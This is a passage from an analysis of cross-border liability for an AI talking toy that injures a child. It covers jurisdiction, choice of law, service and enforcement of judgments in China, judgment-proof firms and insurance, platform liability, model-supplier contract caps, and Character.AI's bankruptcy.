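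A firm that has sent only one bear to Ohio is closer to the decoy carver, and the federal appeals courts disagree about such sellers. In 2022, the Seventh Circuit held that a Chinese online shop could be sued in Illinois after shipping one pair of basketball shorts there, while the Eighth Circuit held that one T-shirt sent to Missouri was not enough. The Second Circuit went further than the Seventh. It let American Girl's case against Zembrka, a Chinese web seller, proceed in New York because Zembrka had taken orders from there for alleged counterfeits of the company's dolls, even though it had cancelled the orders and shipped nothing. KJK's *Personal Jurisdiction over Foreign Companies in the eCommerce Space* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling.

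Selling through Amazon does not necessarily protect a foreign seller from being sued in a U.S. court. In 2021, a federal court in Ohio distinguished direct sales to Ohio residents on Amazon from goods that reach a state through other people's sales, according to Porter Hedges' *Clicks, Carts and Courts*. The article contrasts this with a federal court in western Pennsylvania that requires "deliberate targeting" of the state. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania declined to treat an Amazon storefront as a distributor separate from the seller.

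Most of these online cases concern trademarks and other intellectual property, so courts may not follow them in injury cases. In June 2026, a Washington state judge let two people scalded by an Instant Pot pressure cooker try to show that its Chinese manufacturer's dealings with Seattle-based Amazon were enough for jurisdiction (Law360, *Amazon Buy Might Tie Instant Pot Maker To Burn Suit In Wash*). In August, however, a Texas appeals court removed a Chinese golf-cart maker from a lawsuit over a fatal rollover (Law360, *Texas Panel Cuts China Golf Cart-Maker From Fatal Crash Suit*).

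### A foreign model supplier

An Ohio family can always sue an American model supplier in the supplier's home state. If the Shenzhen firm rents its model from a French company instead, jurisdiction is harder to establish. The family would argue that the supplier has more contact with Ohio than Asahi had with California, because its servers generate every reply the bear gives the child, whereas Asahi delivered its valves in Taiwan and had nothing more to do with them. But the bear's requests may reach the supplier through the Shenzhen firm's server, in which case the supplier might see a customer in China and not know that the child was in Ohio.

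Courts have recently disagreed about jurisdiction over another foreign component maker, the South Korean battery company Samsung SDI. Two men bought its cells for e-cigarettes, and the cells exploded in their pockets. One of them had bought his from a Wyoming seller on Amazon, according to the Fifth Circuit (2025), which at first allowed him to sue the company in Texas. The court reversed itself in December 2025 because the company had structured its sales to avoid consumers and the injury did not relate to its business in the state, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ethridge v. Samsung SDI Co*. In the other case, the company argued that it never meant its cells for e-cigarettes, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld jurisdiction (Law360's *Minnesota Panel Affirms Jurisdiction Over Battery Maker For Vape Explosion* (2025)).

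In the Minnesota case, the victim's lawyers wrote that Samsung had shipped millions of cells directly into the state (Coyle, Bentley and colleagues, *Respondent's Brief in Opposition*, 2026). WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation that supported Samsung, stressed that these sales went only to three vetted manufacturers there and blamed other vendors for selling the cells on their own. The Supreme Court refused to hear either case on 29 June 2026, so the conflict remains (Mealey's, *High Court Denies 2 Petitions In Exploding Vape Cases Against Battery Makers*, 2026).

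A model supplier that sells only to businesses and forbids its model's use in toys would rely on the Texas ruling. Its case would be weaker than Samsung's if the Shenzhen firm was a paying customer with an approved account, because the model did not reach the bear through an unauthorised dealer. A supplier that also sells its own chatbot to people in Ohio would struggle to argue that it avoids consumers. Still, companies can plan around these rules. ArentFox Schiff's *Protecting Overseas Suppliers From US Courts* tells foreign manufacturers and component suppliers that there are "increasing signs" they can sell in the United States and limit their exposure to lawsuits there.

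### Jurisdiction in the EU and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the Brussels I Regulation lets a victim sue a company based in a member state either in that state or in the place "where the harmful event occurred". In *Zuid-Chemie* (2009), the Court of Justice placed the harm where a defective product first does damage in normal use. A family harmed by a device in Hamburg could therefore sue the Dutch importer there.

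The regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU to each member state's law, so the family's options against the Shenzhen firm or an American supplier depend on where the family lives. German law gives jurisdiction to the courts of the place where a wrongful act caused injury, which would cover the burn in Hamburg. French law goes further and lets claimants sue a foreign defendant in France simply because they are French citizens. An EU-wide exception lets consumers sue at home over contracts with foreign traders that direct their business at the consumer's country. That helps the parent who bought the bear recover the price, but it does not cover the child's claim.

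England's courts have comparable power, but the procedure has changed since Brexit. A claimant in England used to be able to serve a German importer without asking a court first. Now an injured child generally needs the court's permission to serve a defendant in Germany, just as in China or the United States. The family must show that:

- the claim raises a serious issue to be tried;
- there is a good arguable case that it fits one of the listed grounds, which include damage suffered in England;
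- England is clearly the proper place for the trial.

A claim over a burn in Liverpool should pass this test, since the child, the doctors and the bear are all there. An American supplier could argue that a Californian court is more suitable because the supplier's engineers and logs are there. That argument is weaker when the family is also suing a British importer over the same conversation.

### Which country's law applies

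A court with jurisdiction does not necessarily apply its own law. Most EU courts use the Rome II Regulation, whose Article 5 sets out an order of preference for product cases. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law normally applies. Otherwise the court applies the law of the first of these countries in which the product was marketed:

1. the country where the victim lived when the damage occurred;
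2. the country where someone acquired the product;
3. the country where the damage occurred.

A child who lives in Hamburg and is burned by a toy bear sold in Germany would have a claim under German law, including its version of the Product Liability Directive, even though the firm is Chinese. If the parents had bought the bear on holiday in Turkey, German law would probably still apply as long as the firm also sold that kind of bear in Germany.

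A defendant can rely on the law of its own country if it could not reasonably have foreseen that the product, or one of the same type, would be sold in the country whose law would otherwise apply. A firm that ships toy bears to Germany cannot use this exception, but it might help a model supplier that had blocked access from Germany if the toymaker evaded the block. It should matter little whether a remote model is a product or a service, because Rome II's general rule for other wrongs usually applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, which is also Germany. Article 5 allows a court to apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country.

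The United Kingdom kept Rome II after Brexit, so an English judge would apply the same steps. France, Spain, the Netherlands and a few other countries instead use an older Hague convention on product liability, which combines similar factors differently. In the United States, each state has its own rules. Ohio starts with the law of the place of injury but can apply another state's law if that state has a closer relationship with the case.

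### Delivering the papers in China

China belongs to the 1965 Hague Service Convention, which governs the delivery of court papers abroad. The family's court or lawyer sends a request, the papers and a Chinese translation to China's Ministry of Justice. The ministry passes them through the court system to a local court, which delivers them to the firm and returns a certificate. Lawyers often allow six months to more than a year for this. China has objected to service by post, so sending the papers to the firm in Shenzhen by courier is not a substitute.

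Serving the lawsuit by email would be faster, especially when a seller's only reliable contact is its marketplace account, but American courts disagree about whether the Hague Service Convention allows it. In *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022), a case about counterfeit Baby Shark merchandise, a federal judge in New York held that the plaintiff could not serve sellers in China by email, but other judges have allowed it. The Convention does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, though the claimant has to look for it first.

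If no certificate arrives within six months, the Convention allows courts in many countries, including the United States, to give judgment against the absent firm, provided that the claimant sent the papers through a proper channel and made every reasonable effort to obtain a certificate. Proper service also matters later, because a Chinese court will refuse to enforce a judgment if the firm did not receive a lawful summons. An American supplier is much easier to serve, since the United States does not object to service by post.

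### Enforcing a judgment in Shenzhen

A Chinese court will enforce a foreign judgment only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that the other country would enforce Chinese judgments. China has judgment-enforcement treaties with France, Italy, Spain and Poland, among others, but not with Germany, the United Kingdom or the United States. A family suing in France would therefore start from a better position than one suing in Germany or the United States.

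Chinese courts used to interpret reciprocity strictly. In a case filed in 2016, a court in Nanchang refused to enforce a Pennsylvania judgment against a Chinese fireworks company because it found neither a treaty nor reciprocity. But in 2017, in *Liu v. Tao*, a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment over a share purchase. It relied on a case in which an American court had enforced a Chinese product liability judgment of about $6.5 million against Robinson Helicopter, whose aircraft had crashed into the Yangtze.

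Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court at the end of 2021 relaxed the test further, so it is now enough that the foreign country's law would allow Chinese judgments to be enforced, even if no court there has yet enforced one. A maritime court in Shanghai used this approach in 2022 to recognise an English judgment in *Spar Shipping v. Grand China Logistics*. The position is less certain for German families. A Wuhan court accepted a German insolvency order in 2013, but a court in Saarbrücken refused to recognise a Chinese judgment in 2021 for lack of reciprocity, and the Shenzhen firm could cite that refusal in its defence. Chinese courts may also reject the part of an award that significantly exceeds the actual loss, so they may not enforce punitive damages awarded by an American jury.

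The family could avoid most of these problems by suing in Shenzhen. The local court has jurisdiction and can serve the firm directly and order its bank to pay. Chinese law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and Chinese courts generally apply the law of the victim's home country in product cases if the defendant did business there. But the family would have to pay for a lawsuit in a foreign language, and the firm would still have only 50,000 euros.

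The firm may have assets in Europe, such as money a marketplace owes it for recent sales or unsold bears in a warehouse. A judgment from a court in one EU country is enforceable in the others without a new lawsuit, even against a Chinese defendant, so a claimant who wins in Hamburg could collect from a marketplace balance in Luxembourg. German courts can also freeze assets before judgment. It is a sufficient reason that the claimant would otherwise have to enforce the judgment in a country where reciprocity is not guaranteed.

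### The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention

A newer treaty is meant to make judgments easier to enforce abroad, but it does not apply in Shenzhen. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, the Dutch government's treaty record, lists it as in force for the EU and Ukraine since September 2023, Uruguay since October 2024, the United Kingdom since July 2025, Albania and Montenegro since March 2026, and Andorra since June 2026. The EU's membership excludes Denmark, according to HCCH, which administers the convention. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Neither China nor Singapore, where Kumma's maker is based, is on the list.

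The convention matters more between Britain and the EU. Mondaq's *The Hague Judgments Convention entered into force in the United Kingdom* explains that Brexit ended the earlier arrangements for enforcing British judgments in the EU. The convention only partly replaces them. Stephens Scown points out that it applies only if the lawsuit began after it was in force in both countries. It also does not remove the need for permission to serve papers abroad.

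HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) also has a limit that could affect the bear. Under Article 5, a judgment for physical injury qualifies if the act or omission that directly caused the harm occurred in the country of the court that gave the judgment, wherever the harm itself occurred. If an English court ordered a German wholesaler to compensate a child in Liverpool, the wholesaler could argue that it did everything in Germany, while the family could argue that the bear gave its instructions in Liverpool. The judgment would also qualify on other grounds, for instance if the wholesaler had defended the case without disputing the court's jurisdiction. Without such a ground, suing in Germany from the start might be safer.

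Enforcement against an American supplier does not depend on the convention. In California, for example, courts generally enforce foreign money judgments under a state statute if the procedure was fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant, even if the foreign country would not enforce a Californian judgment. The supplier could still contest the German or English court's jurisdiction in California, particularly if it had never appeared in the original case.

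### Making foreign firms name an agent

One way to shorten the process is to require a foreign firm to name a local agent for service, a person or company that accepts court papers on its behalf. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention does not apply when a claimant can validly complete service inside the United States. A claimant could therefore serve an agent in Ohio instead of waiting a year for the ministry in Beijing to deliver the papers.

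Section 401 of the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create such a rule by requiring a foreign developer to name an agent before making an AI system available in the United States. The agent would have to accept in writing and be a permanent resident of the country, and the developer would have to report any change within 15 days. A developer without an agent could not deploy its system there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. The Attorney General would also keep a public register of agents, where the family's lawyer could look up the name.

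The bill would cover the Shenzhen firm only if the firm counts as a developer. It probably does if it wrote the software that turns a rented model into a talking bear, because the definition includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system. But the bill also defines a deployer, which uses or operates a system, and does not require foreign deployers to name an agent. A firm that only connected a finished chatbot to a speaker could claim to be a deployer. The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, BillTrack50 listed its referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last action, though the Office of Senator Blackburn has published a broader AI bill with the same agent requirement.

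Naming an agent under Section 401 would not necessarily give an Ohio court jurisdiction, because the bill's agent rules do not treat the appointment as consent to be sued. By contrast, in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that treats a company's registration to do business in the state as consent to the jurisdiction of its courts. Earlier bills in Congress, called the Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, would have treated a foreign manufacturer's registration of an agent as consent to jurisdiction in the agent's state, but they never passed.

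Copyright law already requires a foreign seller that contests the removal of its listing to agree to accept court papers and to be sued in a federal district where the platform "may be found". In October 2024, the Tenth Circuit revived a Utah doll company's case against Chinese Amazon sellers because the lower court had applied the wrong test for where Amazon "may be found" (IPWatchdog, *Tenth Circuit Gives 'Reborn Doll' Company Another Shot at Copyright Suit*, 2024). Lawmakers could make similar consent a condition of selling AI toys.

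The AI LEAD Act would also create a federal claim, which may do more for jurisdiction than its agent rules. When no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign company, a federal court hearing a federal claim can sometimes count the company's contacts with the whole country. A manufacturer like the one in *Nicastro*, which targeted the United States but no particular state, could then face trial in an American court.

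The agent would not have to pay the judgment. Suppose the Shenzhen firm names an Ohio resident who charges 100 dollars a year to forward its mail. The family delivers the papers, the firm ignores them, and the court awards the full loss. The agent has met every requirement and owes nothing, so the family must still look for the firm's assets in Shenzhen. Section 401 does not require the agent or the foreign developer to have any assets or insurance in the United States. Under the EU's Directive, by contrast, an authorised representative would itself owe the compensation.

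## When the liable firm cannot pay

A toymaker with 50,000 euros and an authorised representative with 5,000 can each owe the burned child 400,000 euros. Even if the child wins in the right court under the right law, the two defendants cannot pay the full amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It leaves victims undercompensated and gives firms with little to lose less reason to prevent accidents.

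### What a firm with little to lose spends on safety

The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He calls a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it legally owes, even if it can pay part. His example is a person with 30,000 dollars who may cause 100,000 dollars of harm. Being liable for the full 100,000 affects that person no more than being liable for 30,000, because either would take everything they have.

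In his model, a firm chooses a level of care that costs *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as the firm takes more care, and an accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, assuming it cares only about its average return. It therefore tends to take too little care, and below some level of assets it takes none.

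Suppose a filter for the bear's answers costs 1,000 euros a year and cuts the yearly chance of one 400,000-euro injury from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Expected harm falls from 4,000 euros a year to 800, a saving to society of 3,200 euros, so the firm ought to fit the filter. But the Shenzhen firm can lose only 50,000 euros. The filter cuts its expected loss from 500 euros a year to 100, and the firm won't spend 1,000 euros to save 400. A firm would need more than 125,000 euros at stake before the filter paid for itself.

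A negligence rule would set a slightly lower threshold. A firm that takes proper care owes nothing under that rule, so fitting the filter would remove the whole 1 percent risk of having to pay, compared with four-fifths of it under strict liability. Any firm with more than 100,000 euros would then fit the filter. Shavell found the same pattern in general: between certain levels of wealth, firms take proper care under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts being able to recognise proper care, which is hard when the evidence about a talking bear is on servers abroad. The Shenzhen firm, with half the necessary assets, would leave out the filter under either rule.

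The firm may also sell bears that cost more, counting the harm they cause, than they earn. Suppose the bears earn 1,500 euros a year before accidents. Even with the filter, they cost more than that, because the filter and the remaining expected harm come to 1,800 euros. But without the filter the firm expects to pay only 500 euros a year, so it keeps 1,000 as profit. A safety regulation that required the filter would not stop the sales either. The firm would then expect to pay 1,100 euros a year, 1,000 for the filter and 100 for accidents, and would still keep 400. Shavell pointed out that regulation is limited in this way, because a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

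### The firm that cannot pay and the firm that cannot be caught

The Shenzhen firm may avoid paying because it lacks the money or because it is far away. Economists long treated these as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, proposed separating defendants who are insolvent from those who are never caught.

A firm's lack of money can have the same effect on safety as victims' difficulty in reaching it. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 400,000 euros. A firm that always pays but has only 50,000 euros expects to pay 50,000 per accident, and so does a rich firm that victims manage to reach one time in eight. The remedies differ, though. A court could in principle restore the rich firm's incentive by awarding eight times the loss whenever a victim reached it, but no award can take more than 50,000 euros from the poor firm. Better treaties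 on enforcing judgments would also help against the rich firm but would leave the poor firm's victims with the same shortfall.

The Shenzhen firm has both weaknesses. If its victims could enforce a judgment only half the time, the firm would expect to lose 25,000 euros per accident, and the filter would be worth 200 euros to it.

### How a solvent importer changes the sum

One remedy Shavell discussed is extending liability to other parties who have a relationship with the injurer, as the law does when it makes employers liable for their staff. He expected this to reduce risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. On route A, the German importer has the assets, but it is less certain that it can control the injurer.

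The table shows the filter's value to each business before subtracting its cost. The figures are for a case in which a solvent importer compensates the child in full and recovers 50,000 euros from the Shenzhen firm.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss without the filter | Expected yearly loss with it | Value of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen firm alone | €500 | €100 | €400 |
| Solvent importer, after recourse | €3,500 | €700 | €2,800 |
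| Shenzhen firm and solvent importer together | €4,000 | €800 | €3,200 |
| Shenzhen firm and an importer with only €5,000 | €550 | €110 | €440 |

The solvent importer wants the filter but cannot install it itself. It can make the filter a condition of its order or pay a higher price for the bears. Since the Shenzhen firm gains 400 euros from the filter, another 600 would be enough to persuade it. The importer would still be 2,200 euros better off, which is also society's gain.

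The bargain fails if the importer cannot tell whether the firm has kept it. The filter runs on a server, so the firm can switch it on for a demonstration and off again after the container has left. The importer could pay for regular tests, but if they cost more than 2,200 euros a year, they would cost more than the filter is worth. For a shop that imports forty bears, almost any serious test would be too expensive. A large importer can spread the cost over many consignments, and several importers could share one tester.

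The importer could instead hold back part of the price. If it kept a little over 75,000 euros until the bears had been in use for a few years, the firm would have more than 125,000 euros to lose and would choose the filter without being supervised. But a small manufacturer usually needs that money to pay for parts and wages, and it would have to trust the importer to release it.

An importer that can neither check the bears' maker nor withhold payment from it still has to cover the expected 4,000 euros. Spread over 5,000 bears a year, this adds 80 cents to the price of each one. The increase does not make the bears safer, but fewer families buy them once the price includes the expected cost of injuries. The importer may also stop dealing with firms it cannot check.

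Passing the cost of liability back to the manufacturer can make accidents more likely. In 1995 the economist Rohan Pitchford studied laws that make banks liable for accidents caused by their borrowers. A liable bank charges more interest, which the borrower pays only if it stays in business. Avoiding an accident is then worth less to the borrower, so too much liability for the bank can lead to more accidents. An importer that deducted its expected liability from the price it paid its Shenzhen manufacturer could have a similar effect, because the manufacturer would earn less from another year without an injury.

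Joint liability achieves very little if the importer is itself a shell company, as the last row of the table shows. An owner could set up a new company for each container, pay out the profits and leave nothing for a later claim. Courts can sometimes make the owners pay (called "piercing the corporate veil"), but they generally need evidence of abuse, not just a lack of funds. A company can also borrow against its inventory, in which case the bank collects before the injured child does. Ranking victims ahead of such lenders would leave more for the child and give banks a reason to ask about safety, though honest small firms would probably pay more for credit.

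### Platform liability and prices

A large marketplace can pay, but it does not make the device and may know little about it. Dawid and colleagues modelled a platform in this position. Independent sellers choose how safe to be, while a monopoly platform sets the consumer price and pays the sellers a commission. Consumers will pay more when more sellers are active on the platform. A policymaker seeking the greatest overall benefit decides in advance how to divide liability for accidents between the platform and the seller.

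In this model, the sellers' incentive to be safe comes from demand. The platform can set its price below the monopoly level, which attracts more customers and leads sellers to provide high safety. The platform gives up some revenue but faces fewer accidents. Making it liable can push it to lower its price, but if its share of the liability is too large, it stops doing so. The best rule is therefore either no platform liability or the largest share at which the platform still keeps its price low enough to make sellers careful.

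The assumption that the platform sets prices fits the bear poorly. Dawid and colleagues give ride-hailing and online health care as examples, and contrast them with shopping platforms such as Amazon, where sellers set their own prices. On routes B and C, the Shenzhen firm would usually set the bear's price. Some marketplaces, such as Temu under its fully managed service, come closer to the model because suppliers quote a wholesale price and the platform sets the retail price. Even there, higher demand may not make a toymaker more careful if it can close one seller account and open another.

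A liability rule cannot increase the seller's assets. If the rule assigned the Shenzhen firm half of the child's 400,000-euro loss, the firm would owe 200,000 euros and pay 50,000. Making the platform jointly liable would shift the remaining 150,000 euros to the platform. That is a reason for platform liability that is unrelated to consumer prices.

Other studies that Dawid and colleagues cite seem more relevant to ordinary marketplaces. Hua and Spier (2025) and Yasui (2022) study platforms that cannot make products safer directly but can pay to monitor them and remove harmful products or sellers. Spier and Van Loo (2024) dispute that platforms will police themselves without liability, and argue for carefully designed rules. These arguments favour liability where checking is cheap. A marketplace could test a bear once and apply the result to every listing of it, which a small importer cannot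 do.

### How the businesses divide the loss

Once somebody has paid the child, contracts decide much of what happens next. Model suppliers write theirs to leave most of the risk with the device maker. The versions that three American suppliers published in 2025 show the pattern:

- **OpenAI:** Its services agreement made business customers cover claims that other people brought over the applications they built. OpenAI's own promise to protect customers mainly concerned intellectual property. The agreement generally capped damages at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. It did not let customers offer the service to minors without a parent's consent.
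- **Anthropic:** Its commercial terms had a similar twelve-month cap and also promised customers protection against intellectual property claims. Anthropic allowed organisations to offer products to minors if they added safeguards such as age checks and content filters.
- **Google:** Its terms for the Gemini API banned apps directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. Business customers had to indemnify Google (cover its losses) if they misused the service or broke the terms, and Google's general API terms capped its own liability at six months' payments.

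None of these suppliers promised to pay if its model gave a toymaker's customer instructions for lighting matches. If the Shenzhen firm paid 500 euros a month for a model and the contract capped liability at twelve months' fees, the firm could recover at most 6,000 euros from the supplier, assuming the governing law upheld the cap. That limit would apply even if a defect in the model had cost the firm all its 50,000 euros.

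The child's position differs because neither the child nor the parents agreed to the supplier's terms. Contract law does not normally let two companies sign away a third party's claim. Article 15 of the European Union's Directive removes any doubt, and it also overrides a disclaimer in the toymaker's own app, even if a parent tapped "accept". Section 7 of Britain's Consumer Protection Act has a similar rule.

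National law governs recourse under Article 14. The German importer did not sign the contract between the Shenzhen firm and the supplier, so the cap in that contract should not bind it. If the importer proves that the model was defective, it may recover far more than 6,000 euros from the supplier.

The caps can still indirectly reduce the child's compensation. If the Shenzhen firm goes bankrupt, its claim against the supplier is one of the assets available to its creditors, including the child. A contract that limits the claim to 6,000 euros leaves less for all of them.

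### The waiver for small software makers

Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product has no recourse against that company if it has waived this right by contract. The software company must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market, which under the EU's definition means fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. The test includes partner and linked companies, so a large model supplier cannot qualify by selling through a small subsidiary.

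Suppose a twelve-person company makes the filter for the bear on route D, and the European retailer waives recourse against it. The filter is defective and the child is burned. The family can still sue the filter company for the whole loss, because the waiver does not affect the child's claim. If the family sues the retailer instead, the retailer cannot recover the loss from the filter company, but it could still claim against the model supplier if the model was defective too.

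The rule lets a small software maker sell to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy over one recourse claim. It also gives the manufacturer, which is usually better able to insure, more reason to test the software before using it. But the small company must negotiate the waiver with a much larger customer, which may refuse. The rule also protects only against claims by a manufacturer that integrates the software. An importer on route A integrates nothing, so the Shenzhen firm's waiver would not stop the importer from pursuing the filter company.

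### Why small firms do not insure

Liability insurance would solve the family's problem if the Shenzhen firm bought enough of it, but Shavell explained why it probably won't. Seven-eighths of the premium for 400,000 euros of cover would pay for the 350,000 euros that the firm doesn't have and so could never lose. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the filter and full cover would together cost the firm 1,800 euros a year, compared with an expected 500 euros for going without both. A cautious owner might pay something extra for certainty, but the fewer assets a firm has, the less attractive insurance becomes.

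A legal duty to insure changes this calculation if the insurer can check whether the firm has fitted the filter. The premium would be 800 euros with the filter and 4,000 without it, so the firm would fit the filter. The firm would also stop selling bears that earned less than the 1,800 euros they cost.

Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance can make harm more likely if the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions, such as the filter. An uninsured toymaker with 200,000 euros would fit the filter because doing so cuts its expected loss by 1,600 euros. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it gains nothing from the filter and may drop it. The child is then more likely to be burned, though also more likely to be compensated.

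An insurer can partly check a toy bear's filter. Shavell thought insurers could check safety devices more easily than behaviour, and an insurer could ask to see the filter work. But a device maker can change software in a moment, while removing a physical safety device such as a sprinkler takes some effort. The insurer would therefore need access to the running system, or would have to regularly test bears bought from shops.

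The law could instead require every toymaker to own at least 400,000 euros. This would guarantee compensation for one child but exclude firms that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to cause. A careful toymaker with a filter causes 800 euros of expected harm a year and might be willing to pay that as a premium, but would have to close because it lacked the capital.

### Marketplace insurance rules and AI exclusions

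Some marketplaces already require their sellers to carry liability insurance. In 2025, Amazon's US seller agreement required sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry at least $1 million of coverage, under a policy that also protected Amazon. At Kumma's price, a toymaker would exceed that sales threshold by selling just over 100 bears a month. A $1 million policy would comfortably cover the burned child's loss, unless the seller had let it lapse or it excluded this kind of harm.

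Insurance exclusions are becoming a more serious risk for AI devices. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wordings for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One of them removes cover for injuries arising out of generative AI from product liability policies. If a toy bear told a child how to light matches and the child was burned, the injury would probably be excluded. The insurer might still have to pay if the bear's battery caught fire, because that injury would have nothing to do with the model.

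A seller could therefore give a marketplace proof of $1 million in insurance that would pay nothing for harm caused by what its bear says, because certificates of insurance usually state a policy's limits but not every exclusion. A marketplace or importer that wants protection has to read the policy or require wording that expressly covers the model's output.

European importers have their own reason to check their insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns that the product liability act taking effect on 9 December may expose businesses to new liability that their existing policies do not cover. A company whose policy predates the law may not have told its insurer about software, or about storing and dispatching other firms' goods.

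The Directive does not require any of the liable businesses to carry insurance. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to 2 million euros for death or injury. The European Commission's 2022 draft directive on AI liability left insurance for a later review, and the Commission withdrew the draft in 2025. The Parliament's plan might not have helped the burned child, because a bear's conversation would probably not have counted as high-risk.

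The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices offers a more practical precedent. It requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. A similar rule for talking toys could let manufacturers use insurance, a bank guarantee or their own assets. The responsible person in the EU could keep proof of cover with the safety documents.

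Compulsory insurance can also make it easier for victims to get compensation. In Germany, a victim normally has to sue the person who caused the harm, not their insurer. If the insurance is compulsory, the victim can sue the insurer directly when the insured is bankrupt or cannot be found. For a family with a claim against a toymaker that has disappeared, this right could be as valuable as the cover itself.

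### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Larger domestic companies can also fail to compensate victims in full. Character Technologies, the American maker of the Character.AI chatbots and the defendant in the Garcia case, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company had raised $150 million by 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, and it listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million when it filed. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

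Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company's finances were weak even without any damages. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost 13.8 million dollars a month in 2024, while total revenue never exceeded 5.3 million a month. The company cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, but by August 2026 it was still losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month.

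At that rate, even 100 million dollars would last about a year. The length of a lawsuit matters as much as a company's wealth on the day of the accident. Garcia sued in October 2024 and had reached only an agreement to settle by January 2026. Under the Directive, a family has three years to start a claim and may need several more to finish it. An importer that relies on recovering its losses from a young AI company also risks the company running out of money first.

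The bankruptcy court has yet to approve the sale of Character.ai's app, brand and models, and has scheduled its hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at more than 32 million dollars. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 24.7 million of this is cash. Disney has bid another 20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

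How much injured users would receive is not yet known. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address what would happen to the lawsuits in the bankruptcy. The two bids would bring in about 44.7 million dollars in cash, less than the debts that Law360 reported, though the company may have other assets. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first. People with injury claims usually share what remains with the other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. If those creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, a person owed 400,000 dollars would receive 80,000.

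Any of the families who had settled with the company earlier in the year but had not received full payment by October would also have to claim in the bankruptcy. Liability insurance could help, since victims can often collect from a bankrupt company's insurer.

The buyer of the business does not intend to take on liability for past injuries. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract the buyer signed before the auction required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots. Such terms raise the amount available to creditors, because buyers pay more for a business without lawsuits attached. But a person whose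 share of the proceeds does not cover their claim cannot pursue the business under its new owner for the rest.

People who learn of their injuries after a bankruptcy sale may be able to argue that the sale does not bar their claims. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York allowed some claims over faulty General Motors ignition switches to proceed against the company that had bought the carmaker's business in bankruptcy. The old company had known of the defect but had not given those car owners proper notice of the sale, so the court held that the sale order could not bar their claims. A chatbot user who was already ill at the time of a sale but received no notice of it might try the same argument.

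The sale could also lead to the loss of evidence. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or their data, to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but the conversations may be the best proof of what a chatbot said to an injured child. Lawyers for those children need to ask the court to order that the records be preserved before the old company winds down.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company but usually not those against its co-defendants. If Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy during a case like Garcia's, the claimants could generally continue against Google, whose alleged role as a component maker would then matter much more.

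### Compensation funds

When every liable business has failed, a compensation fund may be the only remaining source of payment. Article 8(5) of the Directive allows, but does not require, member states to use an existing national scheme or create one, "preferably not funded by public revenue". It does not specify how much a scheme should pay. No member state appears to have set up a fund for AI toys or similar devices.

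Compensation funds for car accidents offer one model. EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, and Shavell described comparable American funds, including one in New Jersey to which motor insurers contribute. These funds fill gaps in a system where nearly every driver has insurance. Toymakers have no duty to insure, so a toy fund would have to raise money another way, perhaps through a fee on each connected toy.

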